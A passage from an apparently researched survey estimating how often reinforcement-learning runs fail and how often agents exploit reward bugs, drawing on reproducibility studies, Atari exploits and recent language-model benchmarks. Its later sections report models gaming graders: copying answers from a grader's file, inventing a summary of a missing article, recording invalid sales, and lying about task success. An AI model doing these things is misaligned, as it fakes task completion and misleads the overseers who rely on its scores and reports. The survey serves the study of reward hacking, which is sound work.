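where P is the number of pairs on which the two rankings agree and Q the number on which they disagree. In one of the paper's examples, a reward function gives a safe drive 10 points, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A gamble with a 90 percent chance of a safe drive and a 10 percent chance of a crash is then worth 4 points on average, more than staying parked. A person would probably prefer the parked car to the gamble. The rankings agree on the other five pairs, so the score is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67.

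Participants chose correctly 93 percent of the time with the score, and 95 percent when they also saw a plot of the two rankings. The method would probably do a little worse in a real project, because the expert's ranking in the study came from the true task metric. In practice, someone would have to watch the trajectories and rank them, and might make mistakes. The 65 percent figure may explain why designers rely on trial and error. If many of them can't tell which of two functions is better by reading them, they have to train an agent and watch what it does.

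### Trial and error in 2026

Three papers from 2026 also describe reward design by trial and error. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, a follow-up on whether the alignment score helps people tune rewards for a simulated lunar lander, says that most practitioners still work this way. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* says that trial and error is common even among experts. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, call manual reward design "slow, brittle, and dominated by trial-and-error".

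These statements are not all independent. The last two papers cite Booth and colleagues for the claim, and Knox co-wrote both audits and the study by Muslimani and colleagues. The numbers behind the claim come mainly from eight driving teams and 24 survey respondents. Observation of the 30 gridworld participants also supports it, as 93 percent of them tried at least two reward functions.

Lee and colleagues also tested hand-written reward functions that came with two collections of robot tasks. Agents trained on the shaped versions succeeded 74 percent of the time on 12 tabletop tasks but only 8 percent on four tasks for a humanoid robot. These success rates don't measure how often the reward functions were faulty, because an agent may have failed to learn a hard task in the training time allowed. Still, the humanoid result shows that a published reward function may be of little use for training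 a new agent.

Their own system automates trial and error. An AI model that interprets text and video writes several reward functions and trains an agent on each. It then analyses videos of the agents, describes what went wrong and edits the best function, and the cycle repeats. In one task, a humanoid robot had to push a package to a target with its hands. With an early reward function, the robot always got the package there, but by leaning on it with its torso. A separate model rated how well the robot followed its instructions at 0.30 out of 1, and further edits raised the score to 0.68. Eureka, an earlier system that edits rewards using only numerical results, produced a robot that threw the package.

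## How many runs failed for reasons other than the reward?

The 24 designers whom Booth and colleagues surveyed complained of stalled training more often than of loopholes. Reproducibility studies, which test whether an experiment gives the same result when repeated, give a better idea of how often training fails for reasons other than the reward. In these studies, researchers train many agents on standard tasks, varying the seed, the settings or the code while keeping each task's reward function the same.

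### Three runs in ten

Three of Irpan's ten Pendulum runs failed, even though the task is very easy. The agent earns more reward the closer the pendulum gets to vertical, so it gets useful feedback from the start. Irpan says a 30 percent failure rate "counts as working".

With three failures in only ten runs, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 60 percent.

Irpan's second example comes from a 2016 paper by Houthooft and colleagues on a method for improving exploration. They tested it on HalfCheetah with a sparser reward than usual and plotted the median score of ten seeds, with a band from the 25th to the 75th percentile. The bottom of the band is close to zero, so Irpan concludes that about a quarter of the runs failed because of their seeds. That would be two or three runs. The sparser reward probably made failure more likely too.

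Irpan also quotes a Hacker News comment by Andrej Karpathy, then at OpenAI, who wrote that even when everything is well tuned, "you'll get a bad policy 30% of the time, just because". This is an experienced researcher's rule of thumb, and Karpathy neither supported it with a count nor defined a bad policy. It matches Irpan's Pendulum figure exactly, but that experiment had only ten runs, so the match is partly luck.

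In the same comment, Karpathy said he had recently needed about six weeks to get a new implementation of a standard type of algorithm to work 50 percent of the time on a range of problems, despite having a cluster of GPUs and experienced friends to ask. Someone starting a project with new code should probably expect a failure rate closer to 50 percent than to 30 percent. Rahtz's settings did worse, working only one time in three.

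### Two groups of five seeds

A group based at McGill University examined the problem more systematically in two 2017 papers. Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2017), in *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control*, trained agents on HalfCheetah and Hopper with the popular learning algorithms TRPO and DDPG. They changed one setting at a time, such as the size of the neural network, and averaged the results of five runs for each value.

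They then did ten more runs with the best settings they had found, changing only the seed, and randomly split the runs into two groups of five. For TRPO on HalfCheetah, the two groups' average learning curves differed significantly (t = −9.09, p = 0.0016). On Hopper, the difference was not significant (p = 0.18). Researchers commonly reported five runs at the time, so someone could have presented the two HalfCheetah averages as two different algorithms and concluded that one was clearly better.

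*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) reports the same comparison with identical values of t and p. The two papers have the same two lead authors and evidently describe one experiment, so the second report is not a replication.

The p-value is also suspiciously small. If the groups differ only in their seeds and the split is random, a valid test should give a value this low about once in 600 attempts. The researchers may have been very lucky or tried several splits. Irpan, summarising the result, says that such differences are possible "with careful selection". Or the test may have treated many measurements from the same run as independent. The experiment is good evidence that an average of five seeds can mislead, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

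### Settings and code

Henderson and colleagues also tested four algorithms with different networks, reward scales, tasks and codebases, again with five seeds each. Some small changes had very large effects. With its default network, an algorithm called PPO averaged 2,790 on Hopper and 2,201 on HalfCheetah. With a larger network, also common in published work, it averaged 61 and −1,180. The reward in HalfCheetah is forward speed, so a robot that stood still would have scored higher. But the same change of network raised DDPG's average on HalfCheetah from 4,198 to 5,579, so a developer cannot learn which network is best and use it everywhere.

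The choice of codebase mattered about as much. Henderson and colleagues ran three public implementations of TRPO on HalfCheetah with the same settings and got average returns of 1,939, 834 and 205. A developer who got 205 might reasonably have suspected the reward function, although it was the same in all three.

These experiments did change the scale of the reward. When Henderson and colleagues multiplied the HalfCheetah rewards by less than 0.01, DDPG failed to learn. Earlier papers had recommended multiplying by 0.1 for this algorithm, but Islam and colleagues got much higher returns on HalfCheetah without scaling. Rescaling the whole reward doesn't change which policy is best, so these failures came from a poorly chosen scale.

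Even two correct implementations of the same algorithm can differ, because published descriptions omit details. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) compared TRPO with PPO, which was designed to improve on it. They found nine details in the standard PPO code that the paper introducing PPO mentions only briefly or not at all. For example, the code gradually lowers the learning rate on some tasks and divides the rewards by a running measure of their spread.

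Engstrom and colleagues then trained agents using both algorithms with and without such details. Each average score below comes from at least 80 agents.

| Task | PPO with details | PPO without | TRPO with details | TRPO without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walker2d (two-legged robot) | 3,292 | 2,735 | 3,050 | 2,791 |
| Hopper | 2,513 | 2,142 | 2,466 | 2,043 |
| Humanoid | 806 | 674 | 1,030 | 586 |

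Leaving the details out of PPO lowered its score by 15 to 17 percent. Adding them to TRPO raised its score by 9 percent on Walker2d, 21 percent on Hopper and 76 percent on Humanoid. By the researchers' measure, the details had two to four times as much effect as the choice of algorithm.

Someone who carefully implemented PPO from the paper alone would therefore have got the weaker version, and might have spent weeks looking for a bug in code that matched the paper. However, most of these differences are too small to count as failure in Irpan's sense, and averages do not show how many of the agents learned nothing.

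### A quarter of a million agents

The largest of these studies is *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues, 2020). The Google researchers wrote a single program with more than 50 adjustable design choices, from the size of the network to the handling of time limits, and used it to train over 250,000 agents on five simulated robots.

When the researchers picked every choice at random, their agents made little or no progress. The researchers suggest that some values prevent learning altogether, and that a run with many choices is very likely to include at least one of them. For example, if each of 50 choices independently has a 5 percent chance of getting such a value, only about 8 percent (0.95⁵⁰) of random combinations avoid them all.

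For this reason, they varied one group of related choices at a time and kept the rest at values known to work. One of their eight experiments compared six rules for updating the policy, along with a few settings such as the learning rate. They tried 2,000 combinations on each of the five robots. On Humanoid, the best combination scored 3,435, but nine out of ten scored below 1,224, or 36 percent of the best. On Walker2d, nine out of ten scored below 34 percent of the best, and on the other three robots that cutoff was between 48 and 58 percent.

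This does not mean that 90 percent of runs failed. The best of 2,000 combinations is an unusually high standard, and some of the six rules were designed for other situations. The score is also an average over all of training, so an agent that learned slowly but ended up running well would get a low score. Most developers also start from published default settings rather than random ones.

Some unlucky seeds also don't show up in the study's results, because Andrychowicz and colleagues trained three agents with each combination and used the median of their scores. If 30 percent of runs fail, at least two of the three agents will fail only about 22 percent of the time, so the median will usually look fine.

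A developer may not know that some important choices exist. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that starting the last layer of the policy network with smaller weights raised scores on Humanoid by 66 percent. They remark that papers rarely mention the choice of starting weights for the policy.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, studied how far published scores can be trusted when they come from only a few runs. They trained each of five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games, producing 13,000 scores. The benchmark limits an agent to the equivalent of two to three hours of play. They then repeatedly drew small samples from the 100 runs to see what a paper with, for example, five runs might have reported.

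Researchers commonly used three to ten runs, and many believed that 20 or 30 were enough. Agarwal and colleagues found that a reliable median score across the games took about 50 to 100. Even the medians from two separate sets of 100 runs of the same algorithm could differ by 20 percent. Few researchers have the computing power for that many runs. On the full Atari benchmark of over 50 games, even five runs per game take more than 1,000 days of GPU time.

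Some of the disagreement between papers came from how they scored agents, not from chance. Researchers usually report an agent's score at the end of training, but some reported the highest score it reached during training, which is more flattering. This is partly why one algorithm, CURL, seemed better than an older one called DER. When Agarwal and colleagues also used the highest score for DER, it came out far ahead of CURL's published results.

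These findings are about comparisons between algorithms and don't include the share of runs that failed. But they make it hard to trust claims that a new algorithm has made training more reliable, since most such claims are based on only a few runs.

### Why these studies cannot detect reward bugs

All of these researchers judged agents by the same reward they had trained them to maximise. Andrychowicz and colleagues state in a footnote that they assume a high total reward is the real goal. Judging agents this way is sensible for comparing algorithms, but an agent that exploits its reward then counts as a success.

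Suppose a researcher does 100 runs, and 30 of them end with a score near zero. The researcher would report a failure rate of 30 percent whether the other 70 agents all did the task properly or 20 of them found a loophole. If a better algorithm then helped 40 agents find the loophole, the average score would rise and the researcher would report an improvement. Judged by score alone, the cartwheeling HalfCheetah that Skalse and colleagues describe was the best result anyone had achieved on the task.

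Henderson and colleagues noticed part of this problem in a task called Swimmer, where a robot can score about 130 by curling up and flailing, without really swimming. That score looks respectable beside the averages for PPO (107) and TRPO (214), and the learning curve rises as if the robot were learning to swim. They call the flailing a local optimum, which is right if proper swimming scores higher, and recommend publishing videos along with scores.

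Even if someone had watched all 250,000 agents that Andrychowicz and colleagues trained and counted the reward failures, the resulting rate would apply only to five reward functions that researchers had already used for years. It would be little help in estimating how often the first draft of a reward for a new task goes wrong.

The figures for ordinary failure are still useful to reward designers. If a good reward function fails in 30 percent of runs because of the seed, a designer who tests it with a single run has a 30 percent chance of seeing it fail. Some of the designers in the survey by Booth and colleagues who changed their reward function after training stalled may have rewritten one that would have worked with another seed.

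### Replications since 2021

Later researchers have mostly kept the same design and judged agents by the benchmark's own reward. Their results therefore give better estimates of how often runs fail for ordinary reasons, but not of how often the reward function has bugs.

The most thorough recent figures on seeds come from Tanaka and Mahmood's *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They ran PPO and another popular algorithm, SAC, 100 times each on every one of 59 simulated control tasks. On a task where the agent has to swing up a pendulum, 30 percent of the PPO runs failed. Irpan found the same rate in a tenth as many runs, with a different algorithm and version of the task. Tanaka and Mahmood chose this task to illustrate how runs can divide into successes and failures, so the rate isn't typical of all 59 tasks.

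Tanaka and Mahmood also tested two newer algorithms, TD-MPC and TD-MPC2, on 48 of the tasks. Both algorithms learn a model of the environment and use it to plan. Scores on these tasks range from 0 to 1,000. To measure how much the seed matters, they ranked the 100 runs on each task and took the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles as a share of the possible range. The averages below cover the 21 tasks on which all four algorithms had a 95th-percentile score of at least 200.

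| Algorithm | Average gap between good and bad runs | Tasks with a 95th-percentile score under 200 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | 29% | 26 of 48 |
| SAC | 20% | 24 of 48 |
| TD-MPC | 12% | 17 of 48 |
| TD-MPC2 | 18% | 19 of 48 |

The newer algorithms are more consistent, which gives some support to Tessler's 2020 claim that the field was overcoming its problem with unlucky seeds, though the problem remains. In supervised learning, where a program learns from a fixed set of labelled examples, Tanaka and Mahmood found a gap of at most 5 percent, and no runs collapsed.

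The last column of the table shows that even a lucky TD-MPC run scored under 200 on about a third of the tasks, so a different seed would probably not have prevented these failures. Some of these agents may have needed more training, since TD-MPC trained for 500,000 steps and PPO for 10 million. The scores are also averages over the whole of training, as in the study by Andrychowicz and colleagues.

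The effect of the seed still varies widely between tasks. *GzDRL* (2026), which introduces software for training simulated robots, reports that the final return varied by about 7 percent across five runs of a hovering task with different seeds. Five runs with the same seed produced identical agents. In *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026), by contrast, agents trained with identical settings to reach goals on a small grid with a sparse reward had success rates ranging from about 26 to 67 percent, although they had looked much more alike during training.

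Reinforcement learning on language models may be steadier. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), researchers trained models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters to write code, using three seeds for each of three sets of training problems. The smaller models' scores varied by only about 0.7 to 1 percent between seeds, and the larger models' scores varied less. These models could already write code before training, so an unlucky start probably matters less. But there were only 18 runs, so even if none collapsed, the true failure rate could be as high as 15 percent.

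Differences between codebases have been more persistent. In *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested PPO from five well-known libraries on 56 Atari games, with matching settings and five runs per game. Agents beat a professional human tester in half of the runs with three of the libraries, but in under 15 percent with the other two, which Hundal and colleagues suspect have serious bugs.

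The three better libraries also differed significantly from each other on nine games. One cause was that OpenAI's Baselines allowed longer attempts than the other two. On the game Atlantis, its agents averaged about 2.1 million points, compared with about 0.9 million for the other two. When Hundal and colleagues imposed the same time limit, the Baselines average fell to about 0.85 million. Matching the time limits removed the significant differences on three of the nine games, but the researchers could not explain the differences on the other six.

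Hundal and colleagues also repeated three of the experiments by Islam and colleagues, using a different implementation of DDPG on HalfCheetah. They confirmed that the largest of three batch sizes worked best. But the network Islam and colleagues recommended was no better than a smaller one, and leaving the rewards unscaled was no better than scaling them. Two of the three conclusions therefore depended on the implementation.

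*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models with reinforcement learning, describes a result that the team could not reproduce. They traced the problem to a change in a software library their code used, and now recommend checking for such changes before blaming the random seed.

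## What do studies that count every run or task find?

A few studies report both how many exploits they found and how many cases they examined. Their rates range from 0 to about 80 percent, largely because the researchers chose cases in very different ways. Tasks that nobody picked for being easy to exploit are the most relevant to a base rate. Reproducibility studies count failed runs but judge agents by the reward itself, so they can miss exploits, and curated lists of exploits don't include the number of cases examined.

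### Three Atari games out of nine

Borja Ibarz, Jan Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained agents on nine Atari games with learned rewards. Their system extended the one that Rahtz re-implemented, in which a reward model learns from a judge's choices between pairs of short clips. In most of the experiments, a program replaced the human judge and preferred the clip with the better game score. The game score was therefore the true measure of the task, and the learned reward was an imperfect copy of it.

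Normally the judge kept comparing new clips throughout training. To test the reward model by itself, Ibarz and colleagues took the model from the best run on each game, froze it and trained a new agent on it from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agent found loopholes, and the model's reward kept rising while the game score collapsed. The score did not collapse in the other six games. Of the nine games, Krakovna's spreadsheet lists only the three that were exploited.

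The agent exploited the reward model in three of the nine games, or 33 percent, though with so few games the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 65 percent. The choice of games probably affected the result. Six were standard in earlier work, and Ibarz and colleagues added the other three because they are hard to explore. All three exploits occurred in the added games. If all nine games had been equally likely to produce an exploit, the chance of this would be one in 84. One likely reason for the pattern is that points are rare in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, so most pairs of clips contain no points and the reward model learns little from them.

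Ibarz and colleagues found no lasting exploits in any of the nine games when feedback continued, because the judge could mark down a loophole once the agent began to use it. They did see temporary drops in the game score while the model's reward rose.

A broader definition would give a higher count. When human contractors did the judging, the learned reward conflicted with the game score in three games. In Pong and Breakout, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes get more reward by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalized deaths, which the game does not, and the agent became passive. In Seaquest, the agents never learned to bring their submarine to the surface, whoever did the judging. Ibarz and colleagues had replaced the breaks between games with a small penalty, and an agent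 could more than make up for it by staying down and shooting for longer. The agent scored about 500, compared with 12,400 for a similar agent trained on the real score.

In each of these cases, the reward favoured something other than a high game score. Counting them as reward hacking would raise the total to six of the nine games, though Ibarz and colleagues did not call any of them that.

### Score exploits across Atari

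A game's score can be a poor guide to its objective, as in the boat race. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, trained agents on 60 Atari games and included a rough classification of the games in an appendix. One category is the "score exploit", where an agent with simple random exploration maximises the score without achieving the game's stated objective. They put eight of the 60 games (13 percent) in this category: Beam Rider, Kangaroo, Krull, Kung-Fu Master, Road Runner, Seaquest, Tutankham and Up n Down.

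Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, describe the exploit in Road Runner, a game in which the player runs from a coyote. The agent learns to die at a precise moment on the first level, which makes it repeat part of that level. It earns more points there than on the second level, which takes a long time to master.

Three years later, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, trained newer algorithms on 61 games. Each agent took about a week to train, so they used a single seed for most games. In five of the 61 (8 percent), the agent quickly found a loop that gave a small, steady reward and repeated it for the rest of training. In Bank Heist, bonuses reappear when the player changes level, and the agent kept collecting the same one until time ran out. The other four games were Elevator Action, Kangaroo,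 Krull and Tutankham.

They also noticed a problem in Bowling. Like many researchers, they clipped every reward to between −1 and 1. According to Toromanoff and colleagues, ten strikes in a row earn one large reward of 300, which clipping cuts to 1. The agent therefore earned more clipped reward by knocking the pins down one at a time, and learned to avoid strikes.

Three games are on both teams' lists. Counting Bowling, the two teams name 11 different games, or about 18 percent of the 61. This count probably misses some games, because Toromanoff and colleagues mention the loops only in their conclusion, while discussing why agents play so badly, and don't describe a systematic search. Bellemare and colleagues had classed both Bank Heist and Q\*bert as hard to explore, not as having a score exploit. Two years later, an evolutionary algorithm found the Q\*bert bug that was worth nearly a million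 points.

However, many of the 11 may not be reward bugs. Saunders and colleagues call the Road Runner exploit a local optimum, because an agent that mastered the second level would presumably score more. Toromanoff and colleagues write that the Bank Heist agent failed to reach a good score. The fault in such games lies with the search, by Knox and colleagues' comparison of returns. Bowling is the clearest reward bug of the 11, and it was caused by the clipping, not the game's own score. Clipping may also have contributed to some of the loops, since it can make finishing a level worth no more than picking up a bonus.

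For Atari games, the share is between 2 percent (Bowling alone) and 18 percent, depending mainly on whether one counts an agent that settles for easy points. All of these rewards were ready-made game scores. A game's designers have tested its score on human players, so it has probably had more scrutiny than the first draft of a new reward function.

Other reports about games have no usable total. Dharna and colleagues write that "many" of the high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition to play the dungeon game NetHack stayed on the early levels killing monsters for points instead of trying to finish the game, but they don't give the number.

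### A hundred seeds for each walking robot

Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, came close to producing a rate per run. Their method tries small random changes to the numbers that define a policy and moves towards the changes that earn more reward. It needed little enough computation that they could train each of six standard simulated robots with 100 different seeds. About 70 percent of the runs succeeded on five of the robots, and 20 percent succeeded on the sixth, Walker2d.

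Some of the humanoid robots hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirl. Mania and colleagues write that the experiment shows how prevalent such gaits are, but they didn't count them. They say the gaits appeared with random seeds that led to slow training. This suggests that a normal gait was easier to improve, in which case the odd gaits were poor local optima. A designer who wanted the robot to walk like a person would still be disappointed, since the reward didn't specify a humanlike gait.

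Four of the six standard reward functions in the study by Mania and colleagues include a survival bonus for every step on which the robot has not fallen over. The humanoid's bonus is 5 points, so a robot that stands still for 1,000 steps earns nearly 5,000. An earlier paper had treated 2,500 as the score at which a humanoid has learned to walk. With these bonuses, the random search found policies that made the robots stand still. Mania and colleagues think these were probably local optima, and their best humanoids averaged over 11,500 by walking. They removed the bonus during training, and the success rates of 70 and 20 percent come from runs without it. Those figures therefore leave out the robots that stood still, just as a published paper leaves out early drafts of a reward.

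### Rewards made faulty on purpose

A researcher who wants to study exploits efficiently can start with a reward function that is known to be wrong. Pan and colleagues did this with nine rewards, and in five of them the true reward fell as agents became more capable. The kind of fault made a difference:

| Kind of fault | Example | True reward fell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong weights on the right goals | too small a penalty for changing lanes | 1 of 4 |
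| A different measure of the same goal | average speed instead of commuting time | 3 of 4 |
| The right measure in too small an area | speed measured only near the merge | 1 of 1 |

The total of five is somewhat uncertain. Pan and colleagues mainly varied the size of the agent's neural network. One of the four apparently harmless rewards, for the Atari game Riverraid, penalized jerky flying too lightly. When they varied the length of training instead of network size, the true reward for this game first rose and then fell. With another of the four, some agents exploited a simulator bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting.

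One of the five harmful cases, in which an agent gives insulin to a simulated diabetic patient, is also open to argument. The proxy was the patient's medical risk, and the "true" reward was the cost of treatment to someone who struggles to pay for it. Larger networks lowered the risk further but used more insulin, so the cost went up. Most doctors would probably treat medical risk as the true reward and cost as the proxy, and call the result a success.

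Pan and colleagues also published a collection of 74 trained policies, of which 38 (51 percent) are problematic. The share ranges from 30 to 75 percent across the five faulty rewards. One of the researchers labelled each policy by comparing its true reward with the other policies' true rewards, and the team left out ambiguous cases. They built the collection to test methods for detecting bad policies, and a roughly even mix is convenient for that. The 51 percent is therefore weak evidence of how often agents exploit a fault.

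Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, used random faults instead of handmade ones. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. They generated small artificial decision problems, such as grids of up to 14 × 14 squares, and drew two random reward functions for each. The first, R₀, was the true reward. They mixed it with the second, R₁, to make a series of proxies:

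Rₜ = (1 − t)R₀ + tR₁

When t is close to 0 the proxy is almost right, and when t is close to 1 it has little to do with the true reward. For each proxy, they calculated a series of policies that pursue it more and more strongly, from nearly random behaviour up to the proxy's best policy. If π_λ is the policy at strength λ, with 1 as the maximum, and J₀ is its value under the true reward, the loss from pursuing the proxy too far is

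max J₀(π_λ) − J₀(π₁)

where the maximum is over all strengths. The loss was above zero in 19.3 percent of 30,400 data points, or roughly 5,900.

A loss of this kind differs from an exploited reward bug. If the best possible true value is 1, a rise to 0.95 followed by a slip to 0.94 counts as a loss, but a rise to 0.5 that stops there because the proxy ignores half of the task does not. The percentage also depends on the mixture of problems and on how far the proxies were from the true reward. People don't write reward functions by drawing random numbers, so there is no reason to expect the same percentage in practice.

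The figures 5 in 9 and 19.3 percent estimate the share of faulty functions that agents exploit, which is the second factor in the calculation for audits. They are not base rates, because every case began with a fault. The experiments show that many faults do no harm, at least with the agents and training time that the researchers tried. They also show that a quick check of whether the proxy tracks the true reward can mislead. Pan and colleagues found that the two usually rose and fell together across an agent's attempts, even where agents exploited the proxy.

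### Fifteen thousand labelled episodes

*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, July 2025) appears to report how often reward hacking occurred in a large and varied sample, which the other studies do not. It covers 15,247 episodes, each a single attempt at a task during training, across 15 environments and five learning algorithms, with ten seeds for each combination. The environments include Atari games and walking robots, but three are custom tasks built to elicit reward hacking.

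Three experts labelled 2,156 of the episodes and agreed well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.847, where 1 is perfect agreement). Software labelled the other 13,091, or 86 percent. Six programs each checked for a different sign of hacking, and an episode counted as hacked if at least three of them flagged it. Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that this is circular, and they use only the experts' labels to measure the programs' accuracy. By those labels, 78.4 percent of the episodes flagged as hacking were correctly flagged, and the programs caught 81.7 percent of the hacked episodes.

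Those figures would not hold for a set of episodes in which hacking is rarer. If 200 of every 1,000 expert-labelled episodes were hacked, the programs would catch 163 of them and wrongly flag about 45 of the other 800. If only 20 of every 1,000 remaining episodes were hacked, programs with the same error rates would catch 16 and wrongly flag about 55. The measured rate would then be 7 percent, when the true rate is 2 percent.

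Some of the programs also flag a certain share of episodes almost by design. One flags unusual patterns of reward and sets its threshold at the 90th percentile of the training data, so it flags about one in ten episodes like those it was trained on. Another flags unusual sequences of actions. An agent that has just discovered a better way to play could trigger both programs.

The count also depends on the choice of true objective. For the walking robots, this was energy efficiency, though the standard rewards for these robots are mainly for speed. A robot that ran fast but wasted energy could therefore count as hacking, even if it did what most researchers use the task to train.

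Even with perfect labels, a rate per episode would be hard to compare with other figures. If an agent finds a loophole halfway through training and keeps using it, the whole run counts as exploited, but only half of its episodes do. If each algorithm ran in every environment, there were 750 runs, with about 20 episodes each. Training usually takes thousands of episodes, so the rate also depends on which ones Shihab and colleagues collected. For all these reasons, the frequency they report is not a usable base rate.

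### Language models and flawed tests

Since about 2024, much of the evidence on reward hacking has come from language models. These models first learn to predict text, and companies then train many of them further by reinforcement learning, often on programming problems. The reward typically comes from automatic tests of the model's code, so the reward has a bug if wrong code can pass the tests.

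*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often finished models take such shortcuts. It tested 13 models, all released in 2024 or 2025, on realistic jobs such as searching a log file or building a data pipeline. Each model could run commands and edit files, and each job offered a shortcut. In one case, OpenAI's o3 had to extract certain entries from a 50-megabyte log. It found the answers in a file meant for the grading program and copied them.

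The models took shortcuts at rates from 0 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Thaman also compared R1-Zero with DeepSeek-V3. The two share a design and initial training on text, but V3 then learned mainly from examples and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. V3 took shortcuts only 0.6 percent of the time. This is good evidence that the later training matters, though the two models' training also differed in other ways.

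These percentages come from small numbers of exploits. Each model did 180 tasks, 40 of them separate and 140 in 35 chains of one to seven linked tasks. The rates of 0.6 percent and 13.9 percent therefore probably represent 1 and 25 exploits. A model with no exploits in 180 tasks could still have a true rate of up to about 2 percent.

Thaman detected exploits by applying fixed rules to logs of every command and file access, then checked 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs by hand. Three of the flagged runs were false alarms, and none of the unflagged runs contained an exploit. The second result is limited evidence when the measured rates are this low, because if the rules had missed exploits in 6 percent of unflagged runs, a sample of 50 would still contain no exploits about one time in 20.

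These rates, too, are for how often models exploit a fault when one is present. When Thaman removed opportunities to exploit the grader, for example by hiding its files, the exploit rate fell by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 87.7 percent. That implies a fall from about 6.5 percent to 0.8 percent with no change in the models.

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, covered a wider range of situations, building eight settings that a model could game, five of which involve no programming. In one, a sales assistant can meet its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In another, a model has to summarise several articles, one of which is missing, and can game the task by inventing a summary of the missing article. Every leading model they tested gamed most of the settings at least some of the time. Grok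 4 did so most often, and two Claude models did so least.

Each setting has its own rule for detecting exploits. Some rules are simple, such as checking whether the model's code passes a test that expects a wrong answer. Two compare rates. For example, a customer service model's score for gaming its ratings is how much more often it withholds the rating link from angry customers than from friendly ones. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues set negative differences to zero. This slightly overstates the average, because a model that treats all customers alike will sometimes show a positive difference by chance, and the negative ones can't cancel it out.

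They also compared four pairs of models from before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The exploit rate rose in every pair, by 32 to 170 percent. These increases are relative, so the 56 percent rise they found between DeepSeek-V3 and R1 would take a rate of 10 percent to 15.6 percent. Averaged across settings, the rise was 301 percent for programming and 43 percent for everything else. Part of the rise reflects greater ability, since some of the earlier models could not get far enough in the harder settings to exploit anything.

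### Models that were slow to learn exploits

These benchmarks test models after training. In *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried to watch exploits emerge during training. The group assembled about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of flaw in the tests, and put hints in the problem descriptions that made it possible to work out the flaw. They trained two Qwen 3 models, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, and tried many variations of the training method.

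The models learned to exploit the tests very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt explicitly asked them to look for exploits. EleutherAI measured hacking as the gap between a model's score on the flawed tests and its score on a secure version. In the run it shows, the gap grew about a fifth as fast as the reward. Much of the gap didn't come from hacking, because some flawed tests had too few cases and passed honest attempts that contained mistakes.

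The group then trained models on 371 examples of exploits and tested them on 13 kinds of exploit that weren't in the examples. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B each succeeded about 35 percent of the time. Without that request, the GPT-OSS models exploited about 25 percent of problems and Qwen exploited fewer than 5 percent. Both model families faced the same flawed tests, so the difference came from the models.

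EleutherAI does not report how many training runs it did, so its results do not give a rate per run. The group built reward bugs into training and hoped that the agent would exploit them, but the agent mostly failed to, which is rare among published cases. The group therefore switched to GPT-OSS, which it expected to hack more readily. If other researchers do the same, published experiments will over-represent the models that exploit most.

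### Attempts and training runs

Some rates for newer models are far higher. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collects several. The evaluation group METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80 percent of its attempts at an early version of one set of programming tasks. The software company Cursor used an AI model to review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a programming benchmark, and concluded that Opus had retrieved a known answer in 63 percent of the successful ones. Transluce, another research group, examined transcripts of people using coding assistants and judged that the assistants had misbehaved severely in nearly 2 percent of them, for example by lying about whether a task had succeeded.

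These percentages have different denominators. Cursor's figure is a share of successful attempts, so if the model solved 60 percent of the tasks, it retrieved the answer in about 38 percent of all attempts. Transluce's covers ordinary use rather than tasks chosen for their flaws, but it also includes dishonesty that may not have earned any reward. Rogero adds that findings conflict on whether more capable models reward hack more often.

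None of these rates is comparable with a rate per training run. In the older work, researchers usually trained an agent on one task, examined what it had learned and classed the whole run as exploited or not. With a language model, researchers train it on many tasks in one long series of stages, then test it on hundreds of new ones. The 13.9 percent for R1-Zero describes how a single trained model behaves. It doesn't show how many of its training rewards had bugs, or whether retraining with another seed would give a similar figure.

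The bug in Q\*bert shows that the rate of exploitation per run can differ from the rate per attempt, even for a simple agent. According to *Back to Basics* (2018), which reports the discovery, the trained network that exploited the bug scored poorly in 22 of 30 test games because it couldn't always trigger it. The run therefore counts as one that exploited its reward, although the agent did so in at most 8 of 30 attempts, or 27 percent.

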